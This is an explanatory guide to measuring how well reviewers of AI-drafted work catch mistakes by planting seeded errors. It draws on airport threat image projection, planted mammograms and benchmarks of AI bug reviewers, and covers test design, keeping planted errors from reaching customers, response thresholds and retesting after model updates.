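Suppose an organisation plants 40 errors over a month and reviewers catch 30, or 75%. The 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 60% to 86%. If they also caught 60 real errors that month at that 75% rate, about 80 were present and 20 escaped. The ends of the interval put the number that escaped between about 10 and 40. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many planted errors.

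This calculation assumes that reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones. If they catch only half of the real ones, 60 catches imply 120 errors, of which 60 escaped.

A reviewer who rejects everything would also catch all 40 planted errors, so the test needs some drafts known to be sound. *To Err Is Human* (2025) therefore tested an AI checker of scientific papers in two steps. It planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to see how many the checker found, then went through the 316 problems the checker had flagged in 60 published papers to see which were real.

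#### Threat images at airports

Airports have the longest experience with seeded errors. Their X-ray machines add pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs to pictures of real luggage, a method called threat image projection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that it is used to make threats appear more often, give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measure how many threats they find. Under EU rules, screeners who score too low need extra training and must pass a test before they return to work.

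Screeners at the airport in the study found 88% of the projected threats. But when 51 of the screeners rated a sample of 600 images, their ratings implied that 34% of the airport's images were unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, while others lay where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. By the same ratings, 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray were unrealistic, compared with 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

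Unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the scores probably overstate how many real threats screeners would find. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because people who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test. An organisation could use seeded errors in the same way to compare two review screens, even if it doesn't trust the miss rate.

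An American programme shows how such testing can decay. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's auditors, examined tests by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The TSA used the results to replace images that nearly everyone spotted and to reconsider those that many people missed. But almost 14% of airports sent in no results in 2013. Some had switched the images off for long periods because the software didn't work on new machines.

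The TSA also had people try to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. When it hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran them. TSA officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret, and seven of the ten airports GAO contacted reported trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. A claims manager who plants errors in her own team's queue could have the same problem.

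#### Planted cancers in routine work

The mammogram experiment mentioned earlier is a good model for a live test. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%, an increase they judged too small to affect how the radiologists worked. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case.

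Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where they missed 12% of the cancers, compared with the group's 30% in routine work. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the group had originally missed. The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers, but an announced test would have greatly overstated how well these reviewers did in routine work.

Evans and colleagues suggest making such tests part of routine quality audits. Planting errors more often might also keep reviewers alert, but the evidence for that is weaker. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had volunteers search images for simple shapes. They compared two people searching each image with one person who also saw many extra images containing a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, people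 who saw the extra targets found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people got better at telling targets from other shapes. Planting that many errors also spoils the measurement, because it changes the behaviour being measured.

#### Planted errors in AI output

Most such tests on AI output have measured AI reviewers. Exceptions include Biro's study of doctors and Anthropic's test with dangerous commands. The UK's data protection regulator now lists "mystery shopping", or giving reviewers deliberately misleading information, as an option for organisations that use AI.

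An AI reviewer's test score depends heavily on which errors the tester plants, so a manager could raise or lower the score by choosing different ones. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one tool found 53.3% of the numerical errors planted in astrophysics papers but only 8.9% of the false citations. Nearly all the systems did better on blatant errors than on subtle ones.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested AI models on planted bugs and real ones. Scores ran from 0 to 1, rewarding bugs found and penalising false alarms. The best AI model scored 0.847 on 100 planted bugs but 0.066 on 50 changes from real projects. The planted bugs were familiar mistakes, and the changes containing them had a median length of five lines, compared with 117 for the real changes.

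The true gap is probably smaller. Kumar and colleagues used a program to mark the real bugs by finding which lines a later fix had changed, but those fixes also included formatting and unrelated tidying. On another set of 50 real changes, where people had chosen the correct comments, the same model scored 0.364, still less than half its score on planted bugs.

### Designing a seeded test

#### Realistic errors that reviewers can't learn to recognise

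Mistakes that reviewers have already missed make good seeded errors. Some of the cancers Evans and colleagues planted came from mammograms that a radiologist had read as normal a year or two before the diagnosis. An insurer could change the names on a refusal it later overturned and put it back in the queue. Past mistakes don't include errors that nobody has discovered yet, so the set also needs invented ones, including omissions.

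A planted error can contain a clue that reveals it. When Lijo planted another company's figure in a financial brief, the same number appeared twice, and the AI reviewer caught 89% of these errors, compared with between 44% and 67% of the other kinds. Reviewers may also notice if planted errors always arrive on Mondays or always involve the policy number. Someone outside the team should vary the type and timing of planted errors and drop any that everybody catches.

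#### Reviewers' trust

Reviewers may feel that a secret test is a trap. The radiologists had agreed to take part, though they didn't know which cases were planted. An organisation can likewise tell reviewers that it plants errors and why, then show them each planted error soon after they decide.

An organization that tests reviewers with planted errors should be careful about judging individuals by the results. A reviewer who catches 75% of errors in the long run has an 11% chance of missing at least half of eight planted errors. In a department of 50 such reviewers, about five or six would look incompetent by chance. Results for the whole team are more reliable, and reviewers have less reason to resent them.

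#### Keeping planted errors out of the world

The worst outcome of a seeded test is that a planted mistake reaches a customer. Evans and colleagues gave each planted case a fictitious name and number and blocked it from official reports. For AI drafts, the software can keep a hidden list of planted items and block them from going out, even if the reviewer approves them. At the end of the day, a second check should confirm that the number withdrawn matches the number planted.

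If the planted version replaces a real customer's letter, someone also has to make sure the correct letter goes out on time. Using invented customers is safer, provided their records look complete. Where a block might fail and the harm would be irreversible, as with large payments, the test should run on a copy of the system, even though reviewers may then realise it is a test.

### Comparing decisions with what happened later

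All these tests depend on someone knowing about an error or recognising it. Later outcomes can expose errors that every reviewer missed, as the next morning's reconciliation did at Citibank. A company can check payments against suppliers' statements, and code changes against the faults that engineers traced back to them.

For refusal letters, the obvious outcome to check is whether an appeal succeeds, but few customers appeal. The insurer could instead choose 100 refused claims at random and have an investigator decide each one from scratch, contacting the customer for any missing documents. This costs far more than re-reading the letters, so it comes last, but it can reveal a fault in the evidence that misled the AI system, the reviewer and the auditor.

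Outcomes arrive late, though, and are sometimes ambiguous. A loan can default because the borrower fell ill, even if the decision to lend was sound. Outcomes are most useful for finding new kinds of error to plant in the next test.

### When a result should lead to a change

The organisation should decide how it will respond to a bad result before it sees one, because a manager with a backlog may find reasons to wait. The ICO's guidance recommends setting target accuracy rates and tolerances in advance, and suggests a fallback such as manual review if the system drops below them.

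Suppose 5% of an insurer's drafts are faulty and the insurer wants an escape rate of no more than 0.85%. Reviewers then have to catch at least 83% of the errors. If they catch 30 of 40 planted errors, their 75% catch rate falls short, but the interval from 60% to 86% includes 83%, so they may have been unlucky. If the insurer plants 160 errors and reviewers catch 120, the interval narrows to between 68% and 81%. That range is entirely below 83%, so the insurer can be fairly confident that the review isn't good enough.

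| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers often approve drafts without opening the evidence | Re-review a sample of those drafts within days |
| The interval for planted errors includes the target | Plant more errors, and reduce the number of drafts meanwhile if escapes are costly |
| The whole interval lies below the target | Change the review, then test it again |
| Reviewers mostly miss one kind of error | Add an automatic test or a list of facts to check |
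| Reviewers miss more errors late in the day | Shorten their shifts or reduce the queue |
| Re-reviews look clean but later outcomes don't | Give the re-reviewers different sources |
| One severe error reaches a customer | Hold similar drafts until someone has found the cause |

### After a new model or a new task

A clean audit applies only to the system that produced the drafts. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a test result for an AI agent applies to a particular combination of model, surrounding software, working environment and user. A new model version changes that combination, and new instructions or access to another database can change it too.

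Suppose the insurer has audited 300 letters and found no errors when its supplier updates the model, and then audits another 52 that are also clean. It can't treat these as one sample of 352, because only the last 52 came from the new version. They show only that the new version's error rate is probably below 5.6%, so the insurer has to keep reviewing. It also has to know about the update, which is a reason to require notice in the supplier's contract.

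Moving an unchanged model to a new task has the same effect, because a model that rarely makes mistakes on flood claims may make many more on theft disputes. The reviewers' miss rate may also change if the new errors are harder to see. Hiring new reviewers doesn't change the drafts' error rate, but the old planted-error results no longer apply to the team.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* leaves open how often organisations should repeat such tests. Repeating all of them after each small update would be expensive, and suppliers may update their models every few months. A reasonable compromise is to plant a few errors continuously, re-review a larger sample for the first weeks after any change, and repeat the full audit only before dropping human review.
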